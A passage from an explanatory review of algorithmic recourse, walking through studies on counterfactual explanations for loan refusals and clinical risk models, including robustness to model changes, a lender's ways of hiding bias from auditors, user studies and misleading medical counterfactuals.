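All the distance gaps are small on the 0-to-1 scale, even after a rise of about 60%. Part of the rise may come from approving the people closest to the threshold, which leaves those further away in the average.

Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling, but the evidence for it is weak. They highlight improvements in the number of features and the clearance of the threshold, but the differences between the training methods on both measures could easily be due to chance. Preferential resampling also overcorrected on the income data, where the linear model became 1.77 times as likely to recognise a high-earning woman as a high-earning man. The study gives no figures for accuracy or profit, so it doesn't show what the adjustments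 would cost a lender.

### A model that hides its gap

If the gap depends on the search method, a dishonest lender can build a model around the method that an auditor will use. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this for step-by-step searches, such as that of Wachter and colleagues, when they start from the person's present values. Depending on where it starts, such a search can get stuck at a distant answer.

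The lender trains a neural network in two stages. It first looks for a small fixed shift in the features that would bring members of the favoured group close to approval, while keeping the model accurate. It then adjusts the model so that searches from people's real records suggest large changes, of similar size for both groups, while searches from the shifted records suggest small ones. An auditor who runs the standard search sees equal treatment, but the lender adds the shift to the favoured group's records before searching, so its letters to them suggest smaller changes.

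In the paper's example, the standard search's suggestion for both a man and a woman is to wait more than two years and borrow $210 to $310 less. Adding half a year to the man's recorded age changes his suggestion to borrowing $15 less and taking one more month to repay.

Slack and colleagues tried this with four search methods on German credit data and on data on violent crime in American communities. The shift reduced the size of the changes the favoured group needed for recourse by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 on the credit data and 2.3 to 20.1 on the crime data, mostly with little loss of accuracy. The disparity wasn't always well hidden. With DiCE on the crime data, the changes needed without the shift measured 49.6 for the disadvantaged group and 42.6 for the favoured one, a difference that an auditor might notice. Some of the shifts also weren't small.

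The lender also has to know which search the auditor will run. Slack and colleagues think this realistic, because regulators often publish their tests.

An auditor can start the search from a slightly randomised version of each record. On the crime data, this cut the advantage under the original formula from 20.1 times to 1.2 times, but the manipulated model's accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.3%. Using fewer features in the search or requiring a smaller model also weakened the manipulation, but the smaller model was much less accurate. Listing every profile a person can reach, as Kothari and colleagues do, should avoid the problem, because it leaves the lender no starting point to exploit.

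## Will the suggestion still work once the person has followed it?

Suppose Ana's lender tells her that card use of 60% would have been enough. She owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, so she puts a $1,000 tax refund towards the debt and reapplies the same week. By then the lender has retrained its model on newer records, and the model takes off 0.6 points instead of 0.5 for each percentage point of card use. Her income and years in the job haven't changed, so she scores 30 + 10 − 36 = 4, and the lender refuses her again. Under the new rule she needed card use of 50%, so she would have had to repay another $500.

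The suggestion was valid when Ana received it, and she was able to follow it. In *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, Ferrario and Loi (2020) call this kind of case an "unfortunate counterfactual event". Ana at least has a smaller debt, but someone who turned down a better job to complete a second year with his employer would have gained nothing.

### Why advice goes stale

Lenders retrain their models because customers and economic conditions change. But a decision can change even when these stay the same, because many different models can predict about equally well from the same records. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies reporting that even retraining on the same data can invalidate a suggestion.

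Suppose Ana's lender has three scoring rules that predict repayment equally well. Each gives one point per $1,000 of income, has an approval threshold of 10 and scores her below it today. They differ only in how they count the other two features.

| Ana's change | Rule A: +10 per year, −0.5 per point of card use | Rule B: +10 per year, −0.6 per point | Rule C: +4 per year, −0.4 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
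| Income of $40,000 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Two years in the job | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Card use of 60% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Card use of 50% | 15 | 10 | 14 |

All four changes would get Ana approved under Rule A, which the lender uses now, but only the last would under Rule B. Such failures are likely because the smallest change that works puts the applicant right at the threshold, where a slight shift in the rule can reverse the decision.

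A suggestion can also fail when the model stays the same, because the person's other circumstances can change in the meantime. If Ana's employer cuts her hours and her income falls to $28,000 in the month she reaches 60%, she scores 8 under the old rule. Such changes can also help. If she had needed a year to find the $1,000, her second year in the job would have added 10 points.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, measured the effect of time alone by keeping the model fixed. They took three data sets, on loans, incomes and reoffending, and added artificial trends, such as incomes that drift and fluctuate. They then computed suggestions at one moment and checked whether each would still work if the person completed the change later. They ran three existing search methods, each with a small and a large safety margin, and a new method that forecasts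 how a person's features will move and looks for a change that suits the forecast. These are the results on the loan data:

| Time steps after the suggestion | Valid suggestions, existing methods | Valid suggestions, forecasting method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78–92% | 82% |
| 10 | 39–65% | 89% |
| 20 | 42–66% | 84% |
| 50 | 7–39% | 72% |

Income was the feature that drifted in the loan data, but only the forecasting method included it in its advice. That method's lead is less secure than the table suggests, because the 72% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 41 points. It also had no clear lead on the other data. On the income data, 97% of one existing method's suggestions were still valid at the last step, against 96% for the forecasting method. On the reoffending data, the forecasting method underestimated the trend and its share of valid suggestions fell to 78%, while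 one existing method kept 87%.

The loan figures show the effect a strong trend can have, but not how often the advice in real letters fails, because the researchers chose the trends and the time steps don't correspond to a set number of months. Banks rarely share their records of people who reapplied, so De Toni and colleagues couldn't test their method on real repeat applicants.

Giving Ana a new suggestion each time she reapplies doesn't solve the problem, because she would need time to follow it, and it could be out of date by then.

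### Advice that satisfies every plausible model

In the table of three rules, card use of 50% gets Ana approved whichever rule the lender adopts, though she has to repay $1,500 instead of $1,000. Robust recourse uses the same idea. It means finding the smallest change that would lead to the desired decision under every model in a plausible range.

A real range contains infinitely many models. ElliCE, a program by Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), handles them together:

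1. It starts from the lender's model and the error that model makes on past records.
2. The lender sets a tolerance, ε (epsilon), for how much larger another model's error may be if the model is still to count as plausible.
3. The program approximates the set of plausible models by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the lender's model. The ellipsoid is long in the directions where the records leave the weights uncertain.
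4. For any profile x, it calculates the lowest score that a model in the ellipsoid would give: the present score − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x). H is a matrix that describes how fast the error grows as the weights move away from their best values.
5. It looks for the nearest profile whose lowest score still reaches the threshold.

The square root is a safety margin that grows with the tolerance. It is also larger for profiles whose scores depend on weights that the data don't determine precisely. If the margin for Ana's new profile were 5 points, she would need 15 points under the present rule, which card use of 50% gives her.

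Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger tolerance always means a larger change. To measure how much larger, they built collections of alternative models and counted a suggestion as surviving only if every model in the collection accepted it. They built some collections by retraining with different random starting points, and others by altering the model's weights as far as the tolerance allowed. The results below compare ElliCE with T:Rex, an older robust method, using neural networks as the lender's model. Distance is measured with all numerical features on a common scale.

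| Data and alternative models | ElliCE: survived | ElliCE: distance | T:Rex: survived | T:Rex: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, retrained | 100% | 3.48 | 99% | 3.47 |
| Home equity, retrained | 100% | 3.53 | 83% | 3.12 |
| Reoffending, retrained | 100% | 1.12 | 42% | 0.72 |
| Home equity, altered weights | 100% | 5.06 | 0% | 2.77 |

On the German data, robust suggestions required almost no extra change. On the reoffending data, people had to change 56% more than under T:Rex, and on the home equity data with altered weights, 83% more. These figures probably understate the extra change that robustness requires, because T:Rex already includes a safety margin and the study includes no ordinary nearest counterfactual for comparison.

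In one case from the German data, a 44-year-old wanted to borrow 10,127 marks over 48 months. ElliCE's nearest suggestion changed the loan to 7,584 marks over 37 months and his age to 54. When the researchers fixed his age and other features he couldn't change, ElliCE suggested borrowing 7,073 marks, 30% less than he wanted, over about 35 months and having a registered telephone.

The protection has limits. For neural networks, ElliCE varies only the last layer. All its plausible models also fit the same old records, so a recession can push the next model outside their range. De Toni and colleagues prove that a strong enough trend can defeat any fixed safety margin.

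### The suggestion as a promise

Under robust recourse, the applicant has to make a larger change in case the lender changes its model. The lender could bear that risk instead. Wachter and colleagues proposed that organisations agree by contract to give a person the better outcome if she meets the stated terms within a set period. In Ana's letter, the lender would then promise to approve her if her card use is 60% or less by 30 June. If she met that target, she would get the loan despite her new score of 4.

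An invented example shows what this promise could cost. Suppose the lender earns $600 on a loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on one that isn't, so it breaks even when one borrower in six defaults. It sends out 1,000 letters, and 200 people come back having made the changes their letters described. The new model would approve 120 of them anyway, so the promise affects only the other 80. If 20 of those default, the lender loses $60,000 and earns $36,000, a net loss of $24,000, or $24 per letter. In a severe downturn, the new model might refuse all 200 and half might default, for a net loss of $240,000.

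Ferrario and Loi argue that if every bank kept every such promise in a crisis, the financial system might collapse and nobody could borrow. Lending regardless of the crisis therefore fails Kant's test, which requires that a rule still work when everyone follows it. Breaking promises also fails the test, so they look for promises that a bank can afford to make.

The bank can limit the promise in advance by giving it an expiry date, or by stating that it lapses if a named economic index moves by more than a certain amount or if losses pass a certain level. The conditions must rest on public figures or on figures that an independent auditor can check. Ferrario and Loi see undisclosed conditions as the greatest danger to trust.

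The other possibility is to keep only some of the promises. The bank adds the profiles it has suggested to its training data, marked as good borrowers, so that the retrained model tends to approve them. It then keeps the promises for which the new model's confidence is high enough, or a fixed share of them, and breaks the rest. Ferrario and Loi defend this on consequentialist grounds, as a way to break as few promises as the bank's survival allows, but admit that it sacrifices a minority of clients who couldn't have known they would lose out. They would soften this by telling clients the odds beforehand. A bank might say that it expects to keep its promises in 90% of cases, or 70% under certain economic conditions, and guarantees nothing under others.

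The dated promise looks clearly better for Ana. She can plan around 30 June, whereas a figure of 90% describes the bank's clients as a group, and she can't tell whether she is in the other 10%. Adding suggested profiles to the training data also has a drawback that Ferrario and Loi discuss only briefly. The bank would be training its model to predict that people like Ana repay before anyone has seen whether they do, which could distort its forecasts for everyone who resembles her. A list of outstanding promises would protect her without changing the model.

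Someone still has to cover the cost of honoring earlier suggestions. Ferrario and Loi mention charging higher interest on safer loans, which would shift the cost to other borrowers. In ordinary times the cost may be small, since the lender pays only for returning applicants it would now refuse.

### Getting approved without getting safer

Whether the lender loses money by keeping its promise depends on what the applicant did to earn it. If Ana repays $1,000, she has less debt to service. If she gets her card limit raised instead, she reaches the same 60% utilization but owes as much as before. Registering a telephone, in the German example, looks like a similar change.

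Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) found in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that widespread recourse can make a lender's decisions less accurate even when the changes really improve applicants' chances of repaying. Suppose a model approves people with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance. Refusing them all is a mistake for the roughly 10 who would have repaid. The suggested changes are chosen to just reach the threshold, so if all 100 applicants make them, each has a 50% chance and is approved. About 50 then default, so the lender makes about 50 mistakes instead of 10. If the changes had raised their scores but not their chances of repaying, about 90 would default.

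The theorem applies to the most accurate possible model, no matter how many of the refused people follow the advice. In a worked example with two overlapping groups of equal size, the error rate rises from about 10% to 31% if the changes are genuine and to 50% if they aren't.

Tests on real data mostly agreed with the result. On census income data, with suggestions from the formula of Wachter and colleagues, the error of a linear model rose from 21% to 30%, and that of five neural networks rose from 16% to between 27% and 38%. The error of one model based on decision trees fell from 15% to 5%. The result also holds only if the model is reasonably accurate to begin with, and on one credit data set several models did worse than approving everybody. Nobody had observed what happens to people after recourse, so the researchers trained a separate model to supply the outcomes.

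Fokkema and colleagues conclude that current recourse isn't reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. That is too strong for the genuine case, because their measure counts turning away a good borrower as being as bad as a default. In the example, nobody in the group had a loan before the advice, and 50 people now have loans that they repay. A lender that sets its threshold at break-even also expects neither profit nor loss from people who land exactly on it, just as if it had refused them. The 50 who default are worse off, which is a real harm of advice that aims at the threshold. Fokkema and colleagues expect that their conclusions might change if lenders and borrowers valued the outcomes differently.

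A lender that foresees this can cancel the effect of its advice. If Ana's lender expects anyone within 10 points of the threshold to do what the letter says, it can raise the threshold from 10 to 20. People who score 10 or more today can still reach it, and everyone below 10 stays out, so the lender approves the same people as if it had never given advice. But someone with 12 points, who used to get the loan at once, must now gain 8 more first. This extra work gives the lender safer borrowers if the changes are genuine, and is wasted if they aren't.

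### Suggesting only real improvements

König and colleagues had proposed a remedy for part of this before Fokkema's paper appeared. Their improvement-focused recourse looks for the easiest action that would make the person likely to be qualified in fact, for instance to repay, rather than the easiest change that the model will accept. The lender chooses how likely that must be. This method would exclude raising a credit limit, because that does not make the person more likely to repay.

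The chosen probability matters as much as the ban on cosmetic changes. If the advice had brought each of the 100 applicants to a 90% chance of repaying, the lender would have made about 10 mistakes, no more than when it refused everybody, and about 90 people would have repaid their loans. But the applicants would have had to do more, and some might not have been able to. The lender would also have to know what causes people to repay, which its records alone seldom show.

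The 2025 paper gives another reason to insist on real improvement, which is that recourse can stop working because people follow it. Suppose an employer's model predicts that applicants are good programmers if they have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where people publish code. The employer uses the model to advise refused applicants to be more active. Many applicants use software to fake daily activity, so activity stops indicating skill and the retrained model no longer counts it. Applicants who really did write more code lose the benefit too.

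König and colleagues trace the problem to features that are consequences of being qualified, as GitHub activity is, and not causes of it, as a degree is. Advice to change a consequence weakens its link with the thing the model is trying to predict. Trouble can arise even when the advice concerns a real cause, if the original decision relied on a consequence. In one of their examples, qualification depends on a degree and on how independently a person works, which the employer can't see. With 1,000 applicants, it works out like this:

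- Of the 500 with a degree, 275 are qualified. All of them are active on GitHub, and the model approves all 500.
- Of the 500 without a degree, 225 are qualified. Only these 225 are active on GitHub, so the model approves them and refuses the other 275.
- The 275 take the advice to get a degree, which makes 50 of them qualified.
- There are now 775 people with degrees, of whom 325, or 42%, are qualified. The retrained model requires at least 50%, so it refuses every one of them, including the 500 it used to approve.

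The advice was poor from the start, because even with the degree the refused applicants had only an 18% chance of being qualified. An estimate of each person's own chances would have shown this, but an average for everyone with a degree would not.

The researchers retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice, in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. On the grades data, the acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or from causal recourse that aimed only at acceptance. With improvement-focused advice, the acceptance rate stayed the same in every setting. The difference would often be smaller in practice, because the researchers had made the consequence easier to change than the cause, so the other methods always suggested changing the consequence. Each setting also had only one cause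 and one consequence.

The lender can start by changing its letter to ask Ana to repay $1,000 instead of lowering her card use to 60%. Repaying would improve her finances, but she could also reach 60% by phoning the card company and getting a higher limit. If the model still uses only the percentage, it can't distinguish Ana, once she has repaid, from people who just raised their limits, and their defaults will count against her when the model is next retrained. To prevent this, the lender would have to record debt and limit separately.

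## Do people understand the suggestions and act on them?

A suggestion that Ana can follow and the lender will honour only helps if she understands it and acts on it. Researchers have seldom checked whether people do. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a survey of more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, which found that only 21% had been tested with users.

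### A target or a ranked list?

Upadhyay and colleagues designed a task in which the advice could conflict with facts missing from the model, just as advice to earn more conflicts with Ana's evenings looking after her mother. Participants from the survey platform Prolific played career counsellors to students rejected by an employer for a paid internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses, each worth one more star, from a timetable covering three semesters. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay the rent, and they earned a larger bonus for faster plans that worked.

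The employer's letter contained either a counterfactual, giving star ratings that would have been enough, or a ranked list of the three skills that counted most. The student could follow the advice in two semesters if the timetable was convenient, but following it took three if the timetable was awkward, even though another plan would have taken only two.

Three experiments, with 100, 100 and 102 people, compared the ranked list with something more detailed. This was one counterfactual in the first experiment, a bar chart of how much each skill counted in the second, and two counterfactuals in the third.

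| Compared with the ranked list | Students accepted | Semesters, awkward timetable | Semesters, convenient timetable | Preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% (list: 77.2%) | 2.90 (list: 2.47) | 2.00 (list: 2.08) | 74% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% (list: 79.2%) | 2.62 (list: 2.52) | 2.09 (list: 2.06) | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% (list: 72.3%) | 2.95 (list: 2.36) | 2.00 (list: 2.01) | 75% |

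Students shown one counterfactual were accepted no more often than students shown a ranked list of skills. When the timetable was awkward, they also took longer, with roughly nine in ten of their successful plans using all three semesters, against about half with the list. Most participants shown one counterfactual copied it. Those with a list could see what to try next, so when the top skill was only taught late, many chose courses in the second skill. Two counterfactuals helped when one fit the timetable, but when neither did, most people followed one of them anyway.

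About three-quarters of participants preferred the more detailed explanation every time, even when it led to slower plans, so asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to find out which one helps them.

Upadhyay and colleagues urge researchers to look beyond counterfactuals. The case is strong against giving people a single counterfactual, but weaker against giving them two. The semester averages include only successful plans, and in the third experiment about 28% of the plans made with the list failed, compared with 12% of those made with two counterfactuals. Someone who can't risk a second refusal might sensibly choose the slower plan.

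The list was also more useful than the letter an American lender has to send, because it ranked skills by how much an extra star counted in the model. The principal reasons in such a letter usually don't tell the applicant where a small improvement would count most. Even so, the user studies that Budde and colleagues review had similar results. People generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of features, but a counterfactual that doesn't suit the person may be worse than a list.

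### One value or a range?

A counterfactual usually gives one value for each feature and leaves the reader to guess what happens at other values. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested ranges instead. In one example, the single-value version gives an income of $854, while the range version gives any income between $412 and $1,013 and guarantees approval as long as every other feature is also within its range.

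In one study, 252 American adults saw mock loan refusals. Each person saw either single values or ranges, presented as a table, a sentence or a number line. The 12 test questions asked which change would get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature would cause a refusal if it worsened slightly.

People shown ranges of values answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people shown single values. They were also more confident and more satisfied. Whether the information appeared as a table, a sentence or a number line made no clear difference to understanding, but people shown number lines finished in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 minutes for people shown sentences.

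Of the 125 people shown single values, 45 said they judged an application by how close it was to the suggested one. This is unreliable, because an application can be very close to the suggestion and still fail. Of the 127 shown ranges, 59 said they checked whether the values fell inside them. The test favoured ranges because most of its questions could be answered directly from them, but a person who reapplies needs those answers too. Suppose Ana's letter said she would qualify with card use of 60% or less, an income of at least $30,000 and at least one year in her job. She would know that she could be refused the loan after a pay cut, even if she had paid down her card. But the lender would reveal more of its rule.

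People can understand a suggestion without seeing the reason for it. Of the 252 participants, 69 were confused about why the program had picked the values it did, for instance when it suggested asking for a larger loan. A few suspected that the lender was "predatory".

### Do people prefer smaller changes?

Search programs are designed on the assumption that people will accept the smallest change most readily. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 Japanese employees who were interested in a car loan and had no existing loans. Each person imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income, and gave details of 16 features, such as education, job position and daily hours of telework. Two weeks later everyone received a refusal and five suggested profiles, which required anywhere from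 one change to more than ten.

Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each suggestion was a reasonable explanation of the refusal and whether they would carry it out. The researchers dropped suggestions that a participant said were impossible and compared the remaining 1,738 ratings with two common distance measures, the number of features changed and the total size of the changes.

Neither measure predicted whether people found a suggestion reasonable. People became less willing to act as the suggested changes grew, but beyond a certain size their willingness levelled off. Distance can therefore help identify easy suggestions, but it is little help in choosing between suggestions that all require large changes.

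The finding about reasonableness is weaker than it looks, because the explanations were false. The hidden rule refused every loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and the profiles left income out. One participant, whose suggested profile differed only in having two to four hours of daily telework instead of up to two, commented "Almost same" and gave it the lowest rating. That participant was right, since telework had nothing to do with the refusal. Another, shown ten changes that included a doctorate and two side jobs, found the explanation fairly reasonable "Because I realize how much I'm not enough", though the real problem was the size of the loan. Barocas and colleagues worried about this harm, in which people blame themselves for something that didn't decide their case.

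The ratings depended a good deal on the individual. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that, in a study with invented loan applications, distance matched people's preferences better once the researchers weighted each feature by how that person saw it. People also rejected any change beyond certain limits, which an ordinary distance formula doesn't allow for.

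One way to find out those weights and limits is to let people set them. *GAM Coach* (2023) describes an interactive program that does this. The 41 American crowdworkers who tried it on LendingClub loan data found it useful and preferred their personalised plans to the default ones. Given the preferences in the internship experiments, this is only mildly encouraging, because nobody had to carry out a plan.

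### What borrowers did when they saw their credit scores

The nearest evidence about real behaviour comes from a field experiment with 406,994 customers of the American student lender Sallie Mae. In June 2015 the company began showing customers their FICO score, a credit score that many American lenders use, on its website, along with two key factors that affected it. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, had Sallie Mae send quarterly emails about the score page to a randomly chosen 90% of the customers. The other 10% could see the same page but got no emails.

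After a year, 17.5% of the control group had recently had an account at least 30 days overdue. The share was 0.7 percentage points lower in the group that got emails, a reduction of about 4%. The email group's average FICO score was 0.7 points higher than the control group's average of 676. The reduction in late payments was no longer statistically significant after two years, but the increase in scores largely lasted.

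These averages include many people who ignored the emails. Only 48% opened one in the first year, and the emails raised the share who viewed their score by about 8 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those extra viewers, the effect on them was much larger than these averages. On that assumption, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that seeing the page cut their chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points and raised their scores by 8.2 points. The estimate would be wrong if the emails also worked as reminders to pay. The researchers found no sign that other parts of the emails mattered, but they couldn't rule it out.

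The effect on late payments was concentrated among people with scores between 600 and 638, the second-lowest tenth, where it was 3.2 percentage points. Bracha and Meier similarly found, in *Nudging Credit Scores in the Field*, that text reminders sent to people on low and moderate incomes improved scores only for those who started with low ones.

The Sallie Mae experiment is only indirect evidence about counterfactuals. Nobody in it had just been refused, and the page gave no target that would change a decision. The main improvement was in paying bills on time, which people already know they should do. When 3,511 customers answered a follow-up survey, those who had been sent the emails were no better at identifying good credit habits, since nearly everyone could already do so. They were better at stating their own score and less likely to overestimate it. Late payments also fell among people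 whose page listed no factor they could act on. The page may have worked mainly by correcting people's overestimates of their scores. If so, a lender might get some of the benefit by telling Ana that she scored 0 and needed 10, even without suggesting a change.

Following standard credit advice can also harm people. A credit-builder loan is a small loan taken out mainly to create a record of repayment. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (2022) reports an experiment that encouraged randomly chosen people to take one. The study found no average effect on credit scores, because some people's gains offset others' losses, depending on their existing instalment borrowing. The losses came mainly from people who fell behind on loans they already had.

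### Credit-score simulators

A credit score simulator, such as Credit Karma's, works in the opposite direction from a counterfactual, because the person picks a change and sees how it might affect her score. *Use a Credit Score Simulator to Road-Test Financial Decisions*, a guide by Barroso and de la Fuente from the consumer finance company NerdWallet, lists questions a simulator can answer, such as what would happen if someone opened a new card, took out a car loan or paid down a balance. Ana could skip changes she can't make and try as many others as she liked.

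But the simulator estimates a credit score, not a particular lender's decision. FICO scores use information about debts, payments and credit history, but not income. Ana could see what repaying $1,000 might do to her credit score, but not whether she would then meet her lender's threshold.

No independent test of the simulators' accuracy appears to be public, and the evidence for their effect comes from sellers. In *Study shows consumer credit education can change credit behavior*, an announcement by the credit bureau Experian, Monte (2013) reports that users of a service with personal guidance and a simulator raised their average score from 684 to 705. Monte mentions no comparison group, and people who sign up for such a service are probably already trying to improve their credit. The 21-point rise is also far larger than the 0.7 points in the randomised Sallie Mae experiment, although the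 two studies used different scores and the service offered much more than an email.

### Nobody seems to have followed refused applicants

No published study appears to have given refused applicants a counterfactual and then recorded whether they acted on it, reapplied and got the loan. The experiments used invented applications or imaginary refusals, and mostly online participants paid a few dollars, many of whom judged somebody else's case. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, 167 people each rated 12 prepared explanations on questions such as whether they were satisfying. People who say they would work longer hours to get a loan may not do so.

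*Preference for Explainable AI* reports a recent experiment with real $10,000 loans, but its participants played loan officers, not applicants. They were more likely to override an AI's most profitable recommendation when the explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. This is a bad sign for applicants who rely on human review if the reviewers have similar incentives.

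A lender could run the missing study cheaply by sending every refused applicant the principal reasons, adding a counterfactual to a randomly chosen half of the letters, and comparing the two groups a year later. If 10% of refused applicants normally get a loan from the same lender within a year, and the counterfactual raises that to 12%, a trial with about 3,800 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lender would also need to ask people what they had changed, because someone who made the suggested changes but never reapplied would otherwise look the same as someone who ignored the letter.

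## Can a clinical counterfactual tell a patient what to change?

Unlike Ana, a patient gains nothing from a better score unless the illness also improves. Yaojun, the vegan whose risk score would have improved if he ate meat, was hypothetical, but the same problem has appeared in real hospital data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients without admitting them. One model produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real because doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they treated them quickly and intensively, and more of them survived. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health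 Care*, asthma patients have a lower risk only if they get that treatment. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home without it.

Suppose such a model rates a patient without asthma as slightly too risky to go home. "If you had asthma, we would have sent you home" is a valid counterfactual explanation but absurd advice. Other patterns are harder to spot. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists a history of heart disease and a history of chest pain among the features that lowered the predicted risk. Caruana considers the model good for health insurers but says that it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under current care, while doctors want to know what would happen if that care changed.

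### A pill that seems to do harm

The same thing can happen with a treatment. Suppose 2,000 people have high blood pressure and a pill cuts everybody's risk of a heart attack by a quarter. Half of them have a severe form of the condition, which their records don't show but their doctors notice.

| | People | Risk without the pill | Risk with the pill | People taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,000 | 20% | 15% | 900 |
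| Mild | 1,000 | 4% | 3% | 100 |

Of the 1,000 people who take the pill, 138 have a heart attack, compared with 56 of the 1,000 who don't take it. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 13.8% for pill-takers and 5.6% for everyone else, so the counterfactual for a pill-taker is that her risk would have been 5.6% without the pill. But if all the pill-takers stopped, 184 of them would have a heart attack.

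These figures are invented, but the pattern is common. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, report that risk models often give blood-pressure drugs a weight that raises predicted risk, although the drugs lower it. The weight does no harm while doctors use the model only to predict, because taking the drugs is a sign of higher risk, but it becomes dangerous when somebody reads it as advice to stop taking them.

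### Causes, markers and fixed facts

What a counterfactual amounts to depends on the kind of feature it changes.

| Feature | Examples | What a counterfactual amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment or habit that affects the illness | Smoking, a blood-pressure pill | A possible action, whose benefit the model may get wrong in size or direction |
| Marker that only signals the illness | A liver protein in the blood, the shape of a heart tracing | A description of a healthier patient, with no way to become one |
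| Immutable feature | Age, a past heart attack | Nothing to act on, though it shows what the model uses |

Some features don't fit into one row. High blood pressure helps cause heart disease, but nobody can set blood pressure directly. A patient has to take a pill, lose weight or do something else that lowers it, and each of these may have other effects.

A counterfactual that changes markers of a disease can give a patient little useful guidance. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) used the age, sex and ten blood results of 615 people, some of whom had liver damage from hepatitis C. The study kept age and sex fixed and ran DiCE, a program that generates several counterfactuals at once. One patient had cirrhosis, which is severe scarring of the liver. The model would have grouped this patient with the healthy blood donors if albumin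 and bilirubin had each been more than two standard deviations higher. Albumin is a protein that the liver makes, so a low level is a sign of damage, but raising it with a drip wouldn't remove the scars. Bilirubin is a waste product that the liver clears, so a rise is usually a bad sign.

In a separate run for the same patient, two of the four counterfactuals left both of those results alone and changed only four others. Antiviral drugs clear the virus in about 95% of treated patients, but the model has no feature for treatment, so its counterfactuals cannot suggest them. Alalawi states that the counterfactuals are not treatment recommendations.

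### Four studies and what they tested

Researchers have published many clinical counterfactuals. None of the four studies below tested whether patients who made the suggested changes became healthier.

*A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* (Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2022) used Canadian family doctors' records to study type 2 diabetes. The records included readings from 2,791 people at least a year before they were diagnosed and from 2,791 people without a diagnosis. The program could change seven readings, including blood sugar, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI), but not age, sex or an existing diagnosis of high blood pressure. The study also used a stricter definition of low risk, to avoid suggestions that would leave people on the edge of high risk. With that definition, the program found a suggestion for 882 of 1,361 high-risk patients,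 and every suggestion was valid.

The median suggestion for women with high blood pressure included cutting BMI by 5.3, which for a woman 1.65 metres tall means losing about 14 kilograms. Another common suggestion was to lower fasting blood sugar. Doctors diagnose diabetes from blood sugar, so this is close to advising a patient not to develop diabetes. Validity doesn't measure how good the model is. With the ordinary definition of low risk, every suggestion was also valid, but the model was only 59% accurate on new patients. Lenatti and colleagues left cause and effect to later work.

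In *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways*, Mamun, Arefeen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 159 data points from ten adults with full-time jobs who wore glucose sensors and activity monitors. The model predicted whether a person's blood sugar would rise too high after lunch. In one case where blood sugar did rise too high, the counterfactuals were to eat 5 grams of fibre instead of 1, or to spend 39 minutes stepping instead of 9.

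Mamun and colleagues describe the suggestions' validity of 1.000 as a sign of strong potential for clinical validity, but the score means only that the suggested changes altered the model's prediction every time. The model's predictions were correct 79% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the researchers tested it on a person whose data was not in the training set. Adding artificial data and two of that person's own records to the training set raised the latter figure to 69%.

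The advice to eat more fibre and walk more is sensible because other research supports it. The counterfactuals add only the amounts, which nobody has tested. The data came from a trial that prompted the same ten people to stand more in some weeks and move more in others, in random order. Comparing those weeks would be a more direct test of moving more, though ten people are too few to settle much. Mamun and colleagues say that the advice still needs to be tested in clinical trials.

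Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026), in *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, trained a model on 918 records that was 93.7% accurate. For one patient rated as high risk, all three counterfactuals changed the patient's sex. One of them also lowered the patient's maximum heart rate from about average to nearly four standard deviations below it, although the model generally predicts lower risk for patients with a higher maximum. For a patient rated as low risk, one way to become high risk was to be older.

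Nahar and colleagues concede that nobody can act on such changes and recommend using them to audit the model. Holding age and sex fixed would have removed the most obvious faults, but the remaining changes still wouldn't have been useful as advice, because the two strongest features were the shape of a heart tracing and the type of chest pain. Patients can't choose either, and both are signs of existing disease.

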